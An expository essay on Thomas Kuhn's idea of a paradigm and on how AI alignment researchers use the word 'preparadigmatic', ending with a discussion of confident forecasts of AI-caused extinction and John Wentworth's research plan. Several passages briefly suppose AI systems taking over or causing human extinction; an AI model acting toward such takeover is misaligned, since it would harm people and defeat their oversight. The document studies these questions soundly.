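# What alignment researchers mean by "preparadigmatic"

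## Kuhn's pre-paradigm period and his two meanings of "paradigm"

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems do what people want, and to keep them doing so as they grow more capable. It ranges from mathematical theory about agents and goals to experiments on trained neural networks. Many alignment researchers call their field "preparadigmatic", a word they use in several senses. They took it from an account of young sciences by Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and then a philosopher of science. Kuhn's own usage also varied, and he revised the idea behind the word within a decade of publishing it.

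Kuhn developed the idea of a paradigm in 1958–59, during a year at a research centre for the behavioural sciences. In the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) recalls that the social scientists there often disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers, yet they seldom argued about such questions. He concluded that this was because natural scientists share what he called paradigms, "universally recognized scientific achievements" that for a time give a community its model problems and solutions.

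### Research without a paradigm

In *The Route to Normal Science*, the book's second chapter, Kuhn counts an achievement as a paradigm only if it is unprecedented enough to draw a lasting group of adherents away from competing ways of working, and open-ended enough to leave that group all sorts of problems to solve. Newton's *Principia*, Lavoisier's *Chemistry* and Lyell's *Geology* all met both conditions. A result that settled its subject for good would not qualify, nor would a research programme that raised many problems but convinced only its inventors.

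Before Kuhn, grammar teachers used "paradigm" for a model such as *amo, amas, amat*, from which pupils learn to conjugate other Latin verbs. Kindi notes in the encyclopedia entry *Paradigm* that Georg Lichtenberg compared exemplary scientific achievements to such models before Kuhn did. Kuhn's use differs from the grammatical one in that scientists extend a paradigm to new and stricter conditions, much as judges extend an earlier decision in the common law, whereas pupils copy the pattern.

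Before a field has an achievement of this kind, competing schools divide it. One of Kuhn's examples is the study of light before Newton. Some schools took light to be particles coming off material bodies, others took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others explained it by something the eye sends out. Each school emphasized the optical effects that its own theory explained best, and either patched the theory to cover the rest or left them for later. Because writers had no common body of belief to take for granted, each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and could choose supporting observations fairly freely. Writers therefore responded to other schools as much as to nature. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists and that Newton drew on their findings, but he still judges that "the net result of their activity was something less than science".

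Fact-gathering in such a period is close to random. Without a paradigm or a candidate for one, every fact that might bear on the subject seems equally relevant, so investigators collect whatever is easy to find and add what they can learn from crafts such as medicine, calendar making and metallurgy. Kuhn's example is the "natural histories" that Francis Bacon and his followers compiled in the seventeenth century. They listed heating by mixture, which later proved revealing, alongside the warmth of dung heaps, which for a long time was too complicated for any theory. They also left out details that later scientists needed. Kuhn calls the result a morass. He adds that nobody can interpret facts without some beliefs about theory and method, and that if the facts do not supply those beliefs, people bring them in from metaphysics, another science or personal accident. Schools form because different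 people bring in different beliefs.

Progress is possible under these conditions, but mostly within a school. An Aristotelian who improves Aristotelian optics has made progress in the eyes of other Aristotelians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* points out that even this progress is slow, because members of each school spend so much effort arguing with other schools about fundamentals.

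### Electricity before and after Franklin

Kuhn's fullest example is electrical research in the first half of the eighteenth century. According to *The Route to Normal Science*, nearly every leading experimenter had his own idea of what electricity was, among them Hauksbee, Gray, Du Fay, Nollet and Franklin. Most of them read one another's work, and all borrowed from the philosophy of the day, which explained nature by the motions of small particles. But their theories had no more than a family resemblance, because they started from different phenomena.

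Some electricians, as they called themselves, took attraction and the production of charge by rubbing as the basic facts. They explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Gray had only recently discovered, for as long as they could. A smaller group treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic, but had just as much trouble with all but the simplest cases of conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors rather than an "effluvium" that non-conductors give off, but they had difficulty with attraction and repulsion. These commitments affected even what people wrote down. Almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being attracted to it, because the effect looked mechanical to the people writing them.

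At this stage the fluid theory had no obvious lead over its rivals, since it could barely explain the attractions and repulsions already known. But it gave several of its adherents the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. At least two investigators developed the jar independently in the 1740s. Kuhn thinks someone exploring nature casually might never have found it. By concentrating on one small part of an unmanageable mass of information, the school's members got further with that part than anyone working on the whole.

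Franklin tried to explain the Leyden jar almost from the start of his electrical research. His theory held that there is one electrical fluid and that a body is charged when it has more or less than its normal share. His success in explaining the jar was the most effective argument for the theory, although the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies, each short of fluid, repel one another. Kuhn generalises from this example that scientists accept a paradigm because it seems better than its competitors, even though no paradigm explains every fact they can set against it.

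Franklin's successors could use his theory to decide which experiments were worth doing and which dealt with secondary or overcomplicated effects. They stopped restating first principles, built special equipment and used it more persistently than anyone had before. Coulomb's law of electrical attraction came from this kind of work. People who measured electrical forces with ordinary pan balances had found no consistent pattern. Coulomb built an apparatus to measure the force between point charges, and he could design it only because electricians had already recognised that every particle of the fluid acts on every other at a distance. Kuhn remarks that the result surprised no one and that several of Coulomb's contemporaries had predicted it.

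Agreement after Franklin was far from complete. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids, and electricians remained divided for many years. But they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish one fluid from two, and both sides kept using what Franklin's theory offered. Consensus in Kuhn's sense is agreement on an achievement and the work it opens up, even if a question as basic as the number of fluids remains unsettled. Those who stayed outside the consensus could become isolated. Nollet had been the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, but Franklin wrote that he "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one disciple.

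Kuhn dates the change to between 1740 and 1780. Electricians found few new kinds of phenomena in the half-century after 1740, yet he finds the writings of Cavendish, Coulomb and Volta further removed from those of Gray, Du Fay and even Franklin than those earlier writings are from sixteenth-century work. Researchers had begun to write short articles for colleagues instead of books for any educated reader. More generally, Kuhn associates a group's first shared paradigm with specialised journals, specialists' societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum.

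He thought the pattern was typical and also cited the study of heat before Black, chemistry before Boyle and Boerhaave, and geology before Hutton. He made exceptions for mathematics and astronomy, whose first firm paradigms date from prehistory, and for fields like biochemistry that grew out of mature specialties. He left open which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm. Kuhn took his evidence only from the physical sciences, partly because he knew them best. He also admitted that attaching a long episode to a single name such as Franklin's is an "unfortunate simplification".

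### Normal science and its puzzles

Kuhn calls research that takes a past achievement as its foundation "normal science". He describes it as mopping up, and says that most scientists do it throughout their careers. They make more exact measurements of the quantities that the paradigm has shown to matter, such as the positions of stars or the wavelengths of light. They look for places where they can compare theory directly with nature, which can be rare. Nearly a century passed between Newton's *Principia* and Atwood's machine, which first demonstrated Newton's second law unequivocally. They also fill in what the paradigm left vague, by determining constants, finding quantitative laws and working out how to apply the theory to related phenomena.

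Kuhn calls these tasks puzzles because, like jigsaws and crosswords, they have an assured solution and rules about what counts as one. Pieces mixed at random from two jigsaw boxes may have no solution, so they cannot test anyone's skill. A child who arranges the pieces of a jigsaw into a pretty abstract picture has not solved it. In the laboratory, the rules come largely from accepted theory. Someone who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths must use established optics to show that its readings are the numbers that enter the theory as wavelengths. Otherwise, colleagues may conclude that the instrument has measured nothing.

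For Kuhn, pressing problems such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace are often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. A shared paradigm lets scientists choose problems they can assume are soluble, and they tend to reject others as metaphysics, as another discipline's concern, or as too much trouble. This can cut them off from socially important questions that they cannot state with their own concepts and instruments. It also partly explains why they progress quickly, since they work on problems that only a lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving. Kuhn observes that engineers and many doctors, by contrast, have to take on problems because they are urgent, whether or not the tools to solve them exist.

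### How a crisis differs from a pre-paradigm period

Normal science also produces results that violate its practitioners' expectations, which Kuhn calls anomalies. Scientists usually wait before changing their theory, and they are usually right to. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the earth, was only half of what astronomers observed. Some people proposed changing the law of gravitation, but in 1750 Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply it.

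Sometimes an anomaly remains unresolved despite repeated attempts, and the field's leading researchers turn to it. Each adjusts the paradigm slightly differently, with partial success, and eventually few of them agree on what the paradigm is. Kuhn calls this a crisis. He says research during a crisis very much resembles research in the pre-paradigm period, except that the disagreement is smaller and more clearly defined. In both, people argue about which methods, problems and standards of solution are legitimate. These arguments almost vanish during normal science. In the pre-paradigm period, they do more to define the schools than to bring them together.

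A field in crisis has a paradigm that its members are losing confidence in, whereas a field in its pre-paradigm period has no common achievement to lose confidence in. On Kuhn's account, scientists in a crisis do not abandon their paradigm until they have another to replace it, because rejecting it without a substitute would mean they had stopped doing science. A crisis can end in three ways: scientists solve the troublesome problem by normal means, they set it aside for a later generation with better tools, or somebody proposes a new candidate for paradigm and they fight over whether to accept it. A pre-paradigm period ends, if it ends, when one of the competing schools triumphs.

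A researcher's mood is a poor guide to whether a field is pre-paradigmatic or in crisis. Shortly before Heisenberg's work on quantum mechanics appeared, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that physics was "terribly confused" and that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of it. Less than five months later, Heisenberg's work had given him back his "hope and joy in life". A writer on optics before Newton might have complained just as bitterly, but Pauli and his colleagues had been trained on the same solved problems and could say fairly exactly where the methods they had learned broke down.

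### Twenty-one senses of "paradigm"

Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely, and the best-known complaint about this came from an admirer, the British philosopher and linguist Margaret Masterman. In an essay for *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited after a 1965 colloquium in London, she counted "not less than" twenty-one senses of the word in Kuhn's book. They included a recognised achievement, a textbook, an analogy, a source of tools, a whole tradition, a myth, a way of seeing, and something like a set of political institutions. The count is a little generous, since several entries are comparisons that Kuhn drew in passing, not definitions. But his usage did vary widely, and Masterman used this to argue that philosophers had attacked the wrong target.

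She sorted the senses into three groups. Metaphysical paradigms are world-views, or sets of beliefs about what exists. Sociological paradigms are recognised achievements and the working habits that grow up around them. Construct paradigms, which she also called artefacts, are things people can use, such as an instrument, a classic text, a model or an analogy. Kuhn's philosophical critics had noticed only the world-views. Masterman thought the artefacts fundamental, because "only with an artefact can you solve puzzles". She added that a new science typically starts from a trick or device that works and the insight that it applies to the subject. In her view, the paradigm can function "when the theory is not there", and a formal theory comes later, if at all.

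Kuhn answered in a postscript written in 1969 and published in the book's second edition in 1970. He gave the number of uses as twenty-two, blamed most of the variety on inconsistent style, and said that two quite different uses would remain after editing. He proposed the term "disciplinary matrix" for the broader use, meaning what the members of a specialist community share that explains why they communicate fairly fully and are fairly unanimous in their judgements. He named four main kinds of component but did not claim that the list was complete.

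- Symbolic generalisations are expressions that the group uses without dispute, such as *f = ma* or "elements combine in constant proportion by weight". They often work partly as laws and partly as definitions of their own terms. Physicists resisted Ohm's law, Kuhn suggests, because accepting it meant redefining both "current" and "resistance".
- Models range from convictions about what exists, for instance that heat is the kinetic energy of a body's parts, to convenient pictures such as a gas whose molecules behave like tiny billiard balls. From them the group gets its permissible analogies and part of its sense of what counts as an explanation.
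- Values include accuracy of prediction, simplicity and consistency, and different communities have more of these in common than they have of the other components. Two people can hold the same value and apply it differently: Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory insupportable, while Bohr expected normal work to remove it.
- Exemplars are concrete solved problems from which students, and later researchers, learn how to solve others.

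The exemplar is the narrow meaning of "paradigm", and Kuhn said that it was what had led him to choose the word. His case for its importance rests on what students of physics actually do. Many report that they have read a chapter, understood it perfectly and then failed to solve the problems at the end. The law that they have memorised is only a sketch. For a body in free fall, *f = ma* becomes

mg = m(d²s/dt²)

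and for a simple pendulum it becomes

mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²)

For a pair of coupled oscillators, *f = ma* becomes two equations, and for a gyroscope it takes a form that is hard to recognize. The textbook has no rule for getting from the general formula to each of these versions. Students learn to see a new problem as like one they have already solved, and with enough practice they pick out the forces, masses and accelerations as other physicists do.

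Researchers extend their science in the same way. Galileo saw that a ball rolling down one slope and up another behaves like a pendulum whose weight sits at a single point. Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's point-pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli found a way to treat water flowing out of a tank as if it were Huygens's pendulum, which gave him the speed of the flow. All three relied on a principle usually worded "actual descent equals potential ascent". Kuhn remarks that someone who knew all the words but not the problems could have learned very little from this wording alone.

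With this distinction, we can say that scientists accept the same exemplar but disagree about why it works. Chemists in the early nineteenth century shared the laws of constant and multiple proportion, which they owed to Dalton's atomic theory, but argued, sometimes fiercely, about whether atoms existed. The distinction also makes it easier to describe partial agreement, where people share values and some of their mathematics but have no solved problem that they all treat as a model. Kuhn came to regret letting the word "paradigm" cover more than models. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, quotes his complaint that he had ended up using it for "the whole bloody tradition".

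### What changes when a field matures

Kuhn had doubts about his stages from the beginning. In the 1962 preface he calls his distinction between the pre- and post-paradigm periods "much too schematic". He says that something much like a paradigm guides each of the early schools, that two paradigms can occasionally coexist peacefully in the later period, and that having a paradigm is not quite enough to mark the transition. The main text is less consistent. In the second chapter he says there can be scientific research without paradigms, "or at least without any so unequivocal and so binding" as Newton's or Franklin's.

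Masterman focused on that sentence because it conflates two situations she wanted to separate. Her essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume calls the first non-paradigm science, in which investigators have no working technique and their work is hard to distinguish from philosophy. In the second, multiple-paradigm science, they have too many techniques. Each technique supports real puzzle-solving within its own narrow area, but the areas do not fit together, so people keep arguing about fundamentals and the field as a whole makes no lasting progress. She placed the psychological, social and information sciences of the 1960s in this second category. She argued that such a field is doing full science by Kuhn's own criteria, provided one applies them to each area separately.

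In the 1969 Postscript, Kuhn comes close to her view. He says that all scientific communities, including the early schools, share the sorts of elements he had been calling a paradigm, so a field need not acquire its first paradigm when it matures. "What changes with the transition to maturity", he writes, "is not the presence of a paradigm but rather its nature." A mature paradigm helps practitioners identify challenging puzzles, gives them clues to the solutions, and assures them that a clever enough person will succeed. Normal puzzle-solving becomes possible only with a paradigm of this kind, to which Kuhn now credits many of the features he had earlier credited to having a paradigm at all.

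Kuhn's reply to his critics in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume gives a stricter account of the change. A field that sets out to explain some range of natural phenomena matures when it has theory and technique that meet four conditions:

- Its practitioners can derive concrete predictions about some of those phenomena.
- For some interesting class of them the predictions succeed consistently. Ptolemaic astronomers always predicted the positions of planets within known limits of error, whereas astrologers, with a couple of exceptions, could not say in advance which of their forecasts would come true.
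- The predictive methods have roots in a theory that justifies them, explains why their success is limited and suggests how to improve them.
- Improving the methods is hard enough to demand great talent and devotion.

Kuhn concedes that this is close to a description of a good scientific theory. It is stricter than his two conditions of 1962, which required only adherents and open problems. He calls fields proto-sciences if they yield testable conclusions but still develop more like philosophy or the arts. His examples are chemistry and electricity before the mid-eighteenth century and many of the social sciences of his day. He says he knows of no "therapy" that would turn a proto-science into a science.

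Kuhn also changed the unit to which he applied these ideas. The first edition had defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares and a community as the people who share a paradigm, which is circular. The Postscript avoids this by identifying communities independently of their paradigms, through conference attendance, circulated drafts, correspondence and citations. These communities typically have perhaps a hundred members, and sometimes far fewer. A paradigm belongs primarily to such a group, not to a subject matter. Several communities may work on a topic such as electricity or heat, or the topic may have no community of its own.

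After these revisions Kuhn could no longer use the phrase "pre-paradigm period", and he gave it up in a footnote to his reply. He thought this "all to the good", because the phrase had made a paradigm sound like a quasi-mystical property that, like charisma, transforms whoever catches it. He still thought that most sciences began with several competing schools, and that it usually took a notable achievement to make all or most of them disappear.

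## How alignment writers define the word

Alignment researchers still call their field "preparadigmatic", decades after Kuhn gave up the phrase "pre-paradigm period", but few of them explain what they mean by it. In a dialogue on LessWrong, a forum where many of them publish, a member of the team that runs the site said that people did not seem to share a precise model behind the word, and added, "Most people don't seem to have read Kuhn for example". That is one person's impression, but the definitions that do exist differ over what the field lacks, and none of them mentions exemplars, the solved problems that led Kuhn to choose the word "paradigm".

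### Definitions

Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what agents, goals and optimisation are), has a wiki entry called *Pre-paradigmatic*, which applies the word to fields with "no generally agreed-upon set of concepts, theories, methods etc" for making progress. According to the entry, researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems in AI safety, and people in agent foundations are looking for a paradigm to fit it. For this reason, Dovetail states many of its research problems as requests for definitions or for "deconfusion", which means making a muddled idea clear enough to reason about.

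A researcher who had found the field confusing took nearly the opposite view in a guide for other newcomers. The researcher used the definition in the American Psychological Association's dictionary, which describes a science "at a primitive stage of development" that has neither a paradigm nor a consensus about the nature of its subject and how to approach it. The researcher takes this to mean that the alignment problem has no universally accepted description. That covers only half of the definition, because people can agree about their subject and still disagree about how to study it. Dovetail sees alignment roughly this way. The researcher also mentions people who prefer "non-paradigmatic" because they doubt that the field will ever settle on one paradigm, and lists several "paradigms" within the field, including early work on AI systems that rewrite their own code and later work on systems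 built by deep learning.

Other writers define "paradigm" and leave readers to work out what "preparadigmatic" means. John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, equates a paradigm with a set of shared frames, or ways of carving up a problem. Lee Sharkey, who works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, defines a paradigm as a set of concepts that includes theories, research methods, postulates and standards for judging whether a contribution is legitimate. Sharkey's wording matches a general encyclopedia's definition. Jang, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, summarises Sharkey's argument and describes paradigms more briefly, as shared frameworks of concepts, methods and standards. In Jang's account of Kuhn, a field is preparadigmatic if it has not settled on "any shared framework at all".

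Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability was never preparadigmatic because its researchers inherited a framework from computational neuroscience, even though he thinks that framework is flawed. By that standard, a field can very easily count as having a paradigm.

These definitions all use "paradigm" in the broad sense that Kuhn later called the "disciplinary matrix". Under any of them, a field could stop being preparadigmatic by adopting a shared vocabulary and toolkit before it had solved anything.

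### Uses in 2026

Some recent writers use "paradigm" for any established approach. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, revisits an essay of the same name that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published ten years earlier. Christiano argued that people might build advanced AI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that alignment researchers should study this case first. Morgan S credits the essay with starting a "prosaic alignment paradigm" that has become more or less the standard way of thinking, even among people who have forgotten the original arguments. Kuhn would probably not have counted the essay as a paradigm, because it posed a problem and Christiano wrote that he did not think anyone would know how to align such a system.

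*What just happened?* similarly describes a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm, and argues that it helped the three leading AI companies push towards more powerful systems in the name of safety. Anyone who accepts either description agrees that alignment has a paradigm, even if they think it's a bad one.

"Paradigm" can also mean little more than a category of research. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses Google Scholar to track the growth of four "paradigms" and finds an imbalance between them: methods that reduce human preferences to a single reward signal, methods that keep competing objectives separate, work on pluralism and democratic legitimacy, and systems that ask for clarification as they go. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) divides mechanistic interpretability into three "complementary paradigms": explaining models after training, designing models that are easier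 to interpret, and understanding behaviours and capabilities as they emerge. Findings from one of these approaches guide work in another, whereas Kuhn's schools compete until one triumphs. If "paradigm" means a category of research, a field is no longer preparadigmatic once its papers have been sorted into categories.

Several other works describe specific things that alignment lacks. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates three goals that researchers call alignment: making AI systems reliable at their tasks, giving them good social judgement, and preventing them from taking over. It argues that people must distinguish these goals before they can ask whether one comes at the expense of another. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) examines English-language papers on language technology. Many of them leave unclear what the researchers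 want to align a system with, whose values they mean and how far their results generalise, so readers often have no common basis for comparing studies. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability "largely a qualitative science" and notes that its researchers do not share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

Of these works, Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses Kuhn most directly. Navaie starts from the values that Kuhn thought scientists share, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, and adds one for alignment, a margin of safety under worst-case uncertainty. Navaie's main complaint is that alignment researchers rarely check one another's claims. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break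 the paper's central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone, but even the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, about 28 per cent of papers, would make independent checks uncommon.

The table shows which parts of a paradigm each writer or work names as missing or present. None of them names an exemplar.

| Source | Field described | Components named |
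|---|---|---|
| *Pre-paradigmatic* | Alignment and agent foundations | Concepts, theories and methods (missing); problems (present) |
| Psychological association's dictionary | Any science | Nature of the subject; how to approach it (missing) |
| Newcomers' guide | AI safety | Description of the problem (missing) |
| Sharkey | Mechanistic interpretability | Concepts, theories, methods and standards (present) |
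| Jang | Any science | Concepts, methods and standards (missing) |
| Morgan S | Alignment | A standard way of thinking (present) |
| *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* | Alignment of language models | Methods (present) |
| *Understanding AI from the Inside* | Mechanistic interpretability | Methods (present) |
| *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* | Alignment | A single agreed problem (missing) |
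| *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* | Alignment research on language technology | Clear targets; a basis for comparison (missing) |
| *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* | Mechanistic interpretability | Mathematical principles; a formal definition (missing) |
| Navaie | AI safety and alignment | Independent verification (missing) |

### A field, a subfield or a style of work

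Writers also differ on whether they apply "preparadigmatic" to a whole field or to a subfield. Most apply it to alignment as a whole. Dovetail applies it to both alignment and agent foundations, while Sharkey denies only that mechanistic interpretability is preparadigmatic. These claims are compatible, because a subfield can have a paradigm while the larger field has none. One forum writer thinks Kuhn's scheme fits interpretability better than it fits alignment in general, because interpretability researchers have fairly capable AI systems to study. Kuhn's later view that paradigms belong to small communities of specialists also favours applying the word to subfields, since "alignment" now covers many such communities.

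Other writers use the adjective for a style of work. A commenter on a post about building a paradigm for alignment proposed classifying individual research agendas this way. They called neural network interpretability paradigmatic, along with work on biased datasets and generalisation in machine learning. The commenter described the pre-paradigmatic agendas as fuzzier and less well defined. These were agent foundations, as practised at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Christiano's alignment proposals, such as iterated amplification, a scheme for training AI systems with the help of other AI systems.

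Another commenter agreed about which agendas are paradigmatic, but argued that they are so because the "tribe" of machine-learning researchers supports them. A few years earlier, the commenter recalled, dataset bias had been a strange topic that could end a machine-learning career. By the same reasoning, agent foundations and Christiano's proposals are also paradigmatic within the smaller community of effective altruists and rationalists who support them. Although the commenter had quoted a passage on Kuhn's two meanings of "paradigm", one of which is a common model such as Newton's *Principia*, they classified the agendas by who backs them.

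Kuhn would have agreed that a paradigm belongs to a community, but he also required the community to share an achievement. Agent foundations probably doesn't pass even the commenter's looser test. Elsewhere on the forum, one writer remarked that most people doing MIRI-style research think most of the others are going about it all wrong, and another reported the same experience.

If "preparadigmatic" describes a style of work rather than a stage of a field, researchers can do preparadigmatic work in a mature field, or routine experiments in a field with no paradigm. The commenter on agendas also reported that several fund managers in effective altruism had said they wanted to support pre-paradigmatic research. Funders can pay for more of a style of work, but a field being at an early stage does not show that exploratory work is the best thing to fund.

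### Five senses and how to tell them apart

Most uses of the word fall under one of five senses, or combine two of them. Readers can tell which sense a writer means from the event the writer says would end the preparadigmatic state.

- In the problem sense, researchers do not agree on what they are trying to solve. The state would end when they accepted a common description of the problem.
- In the method sense, they do not agree on how to do research or how to judge it. It would end when rival groups used the same standards and usually reached the same verdict on a piece of work.
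- In the exemplar sense, they have no solved problem from which to learn how to solve others. It would end when somebody solved one and other researchers began to model their own work on the solution.
- In the theory sense, they have no unifying theory. It would end when one theory explained results that they now treat separately.
- In the evaluative sense, they have no paradigm that the speaker thinks good. It would end when a good one appeared, or when the speaker came to think better of an existing one.

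By this test, the newcomers' guide uses the problem sense, since agreement on a description of alignment would be enough to end the preparadigmatic state. Dovetail combines the method and theory senses and rules out the problem sense. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* thinks in terms of exemplars. The commenter says that groups rarely agree about the nature of a thing, but when someone makes it work, everyone has to concede that it works, whatever they think of that person's concepts.

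The post gives an example of the evaluative sense. Its writer recalls Wentworth saying that alignment does not have a good paradigm yet and guessing that it is perhaps three paradigms away from the right one. On that view, the field could adopt two more paradigms and still not have the right one.

Leo Gao calls alignment "largely preparadigmatic" and infers that it may well need a paradigm shift before researchers can make substantial progress. In Kuhn's scheme, a shift replaces one paradigm with another, so a field without a paradigm cannot undergo a shift. Gao might mean that alignment needs its first paradigm, or that it needs to replace inadequate ones, and researchers would look for different things in each case.

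A field can also be preparadigmatic in one sense but not in another. Electricians after Franklin shared an exemplar but still disagreed about the number of electrical fluids, so their field stopped being preparadigmatic in the exemplar sense before it had an agreed theory.

### A worked example: confident forecasts of extinction

The choice of sense matters most when someone draws a conclusion from the word. In *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, shminux (2023) asked how anyone could be very confident that AI will or won't cause human extinction. shminux observed that alignment researchers generally accept that their field is preparadigmatic, yet plenty of people are quite sure that AI will end in doom or that the danger will fizzle out. In what shminux admitted was a caricature, the pessimists reason that there are many ways to die, one chance to get it right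 and no step-by-step instructions, while the optimists reason that AI is one more disruptive invention and that all such inventions so far have been a net benefit. shminux could follow both arguments but could not see how either justified such confidence.

In the comments below the post, shminux accepted estimates between 10 and 90 per cent but thought that more extreme ones went beyond what people understand. The argument therefore assumes that alignment is preparadigmatic and that nobody in a preparadigmatic field understands its subject well enough to justify an extreme probability.

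Some readers answered that if most futures end in extinction, a high estimate is correct regardless of what a scientific field has agreed on. This does not address shminux's question, which was how much confidence people can justify. A forecaster could turn out to be right about extinction without having had good reasons.

Another reader pointed to how evidence changes probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and evidence multiplies the odds. Going from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies them by 81, from 1/9 to 9. Going from 0.01 to 1 per cent multiplies them by about 101, but going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies them by only 11. So if evidence in a preparadigmatic field can justify moving somebody from 10 to 90 per cent, shminux needs a further reason why it could never justify moving them to 99. Whether such a reason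 exists depends on what the field lacks.

The argument is strongest in the method sense. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that at any given moment most alignment research could be correct or most could be incorrect, and that people may be unable to tell which. Any forecast based on that research should therefore be doubted too, whether it is optimistic or pessimistic. shminux's complaint that the predictions have "neither empirical confirmation, nor sound science" behind them fits this sense best. But it does not apply to forecasts based on something else, such as the history of other technologies, or to forecasters who have tested their judgement in other domains, so those forecasts would have to be criticized on other grounds.

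The argument is weaker in the problem sense. Researchers who disagree about whether alignment means reliability, social judgement or preventing a takeover may have different priorities, and their disagreement is not evidence about how likely a takeover is. Disagreement about how AI would cause a catastrophe matters more. The founders of the AI company Mechanize have complained that there is no standard case for AI risk that they can respond to, and they suspect motivated reasoning when so many different arguments reach the same conclusion. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that such variety is not strong evidence against the risk in a preparadigmatic field, but still became wary of assigning high probabilities to doom. That caution seems right if each forecaster relies on a mechanism that most of the others reject, though having several plausible and independent mechanisms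 would make extinction more likely.

A missing exemplar counts mainly against confident optimism, because if nobody has solved a comparable problem, optimists cannot point to a record of success. Pessimists already cite the lack of instructions as part of their case, so it gives them no reason to move towards 50 per cent. Optimists can answer that people have made other technologies safe by building them, testing them and fixing what went wrong. The dispute is then about whether AI will allow enough attempts.

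The lack of a theory also does not rule out confident general predictions. One reader compared AI to an airliner that has lost every control except its throttle. A pilot without a theory of flying by throttle alone cannot say how long the flight will last or where it will end, but knows that the plane will come to a stop and that few of the possible ways of stopping are good. The comparison supports confidence without a detailed theory, provided that the pilot knows roughly how likely each kind of landing is. The pilot knows this from experience and ordinary physics. For AI, forecasters disagree about how likely each outcome is, and counting the bad outcomes does not settle the disagreement. Another reader objected that bad outcomes could vastly outnumber good ones and still have a tiny total probability. Optimists can also do without a theory up to a point. Jang notes that people had steam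 engines before thermodynamics and vaccines before germ theory.

In the evaluative sense, the argument can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone thinks alignment has paradigms but needs three more before it reaches the right one, and expects very powerful AI soon. That person has a reason to be confident that researchers will run out of time. A colleague who thinks an existing paradigm is good enough will reject shminux's first premise, and the two will have to argue about whether that paradigm is good enough before they can argue about the forecast.

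## No agreed problems

Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021), a set of questions and answers about his research priorities, describes in detail what it is like for a field to lack agreed problems. Wentworth thinks that people are "fundamentally confused" about agency and alignment, by which he means that they lack the right frames. When they think about either subject, they do not know:

- which questions are the most important to ask
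- which approximations work
- what they need to pay attention to and what they can safely ignore
- how to break the problem, or the system they are studying, into parts

Anyone can make up answers to these questions, but Wentworth complains that the current answers probably won't generalise. An approximation that works for one class of neural networks may fail for the next design, and he would not expect it to hold for a bacterium. Researchers can list ways alignment might go wrong, but they cannot tell which ones need their attention and which will mostly be resolved without it. They can also divide alignment into subproblems, but a division that makes some difficulties clearer may hide others.

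He contrasts this with putting satellites into orbit. The people who do that know the main subproblems and which approximations they can make, and they are fairly confident that their field's way of framing the task will also work for the next mission.

*The Plan* lists several questions for which Wentworth thinks nobody has the right framing. One is whether the bacterium *E. coli* is an agent, and whether it has a model of the world or anything like a goal. Another is how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another when the two may understand the world completely differently. The second question is close to the alignment problem, with an AI system as the helper. The first is relevant because Wentworth wants a theory that covers organisms, markets and organisations as well as AI. He expects such a theory to be easier to find, because there is plenty of data about existing agents,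 and more likely to apply to future AI systems.

*The Plan* (2023), a later version of the plan, describes how Wentworth once tested a toy version of the bacterium question. He took a set of differential equations that model how *E. coli* moves in response to chemicals, and looked for a simple probabilistic model of the world embedded in them. The equations for matching one to the other were linear, so the search was feasible. But the results were extremely unstable, because his definition did not specify precisely what should count as a match. Wentworth concluded that obvious definitions of an embedded agent leave out constraints that people rely on without noticing. One such constraint may be that the variables in an agent's world model should correspond to things in its surroundings.

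### Gliders and the moon

Wentworth's strategy is to reduce this confusion before trying to improve alignment by trial and error. Engineers often build something, measure how well it does and change it, but this only helps if the measure tracks what they want. A company that tests changes to its website against the wrong metric will not become profitable that way, and working on the range of gliders will not get anyone to the moon. Wentworth accepts that researchers can invent measures of alignment, but he doubts that better scores on them would bring anyone much closer to an aligned AI system with human-level generality.

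He therefore expects nearly all the gains to come from better understanding. In 2021 his median estimate was that such systems would arrive in 10 to 15 years, but he said the date hardly affected his choice of work. He would continue that work until about 18 to 24 months remained, then build the best thing he could with whatever people understood by then.

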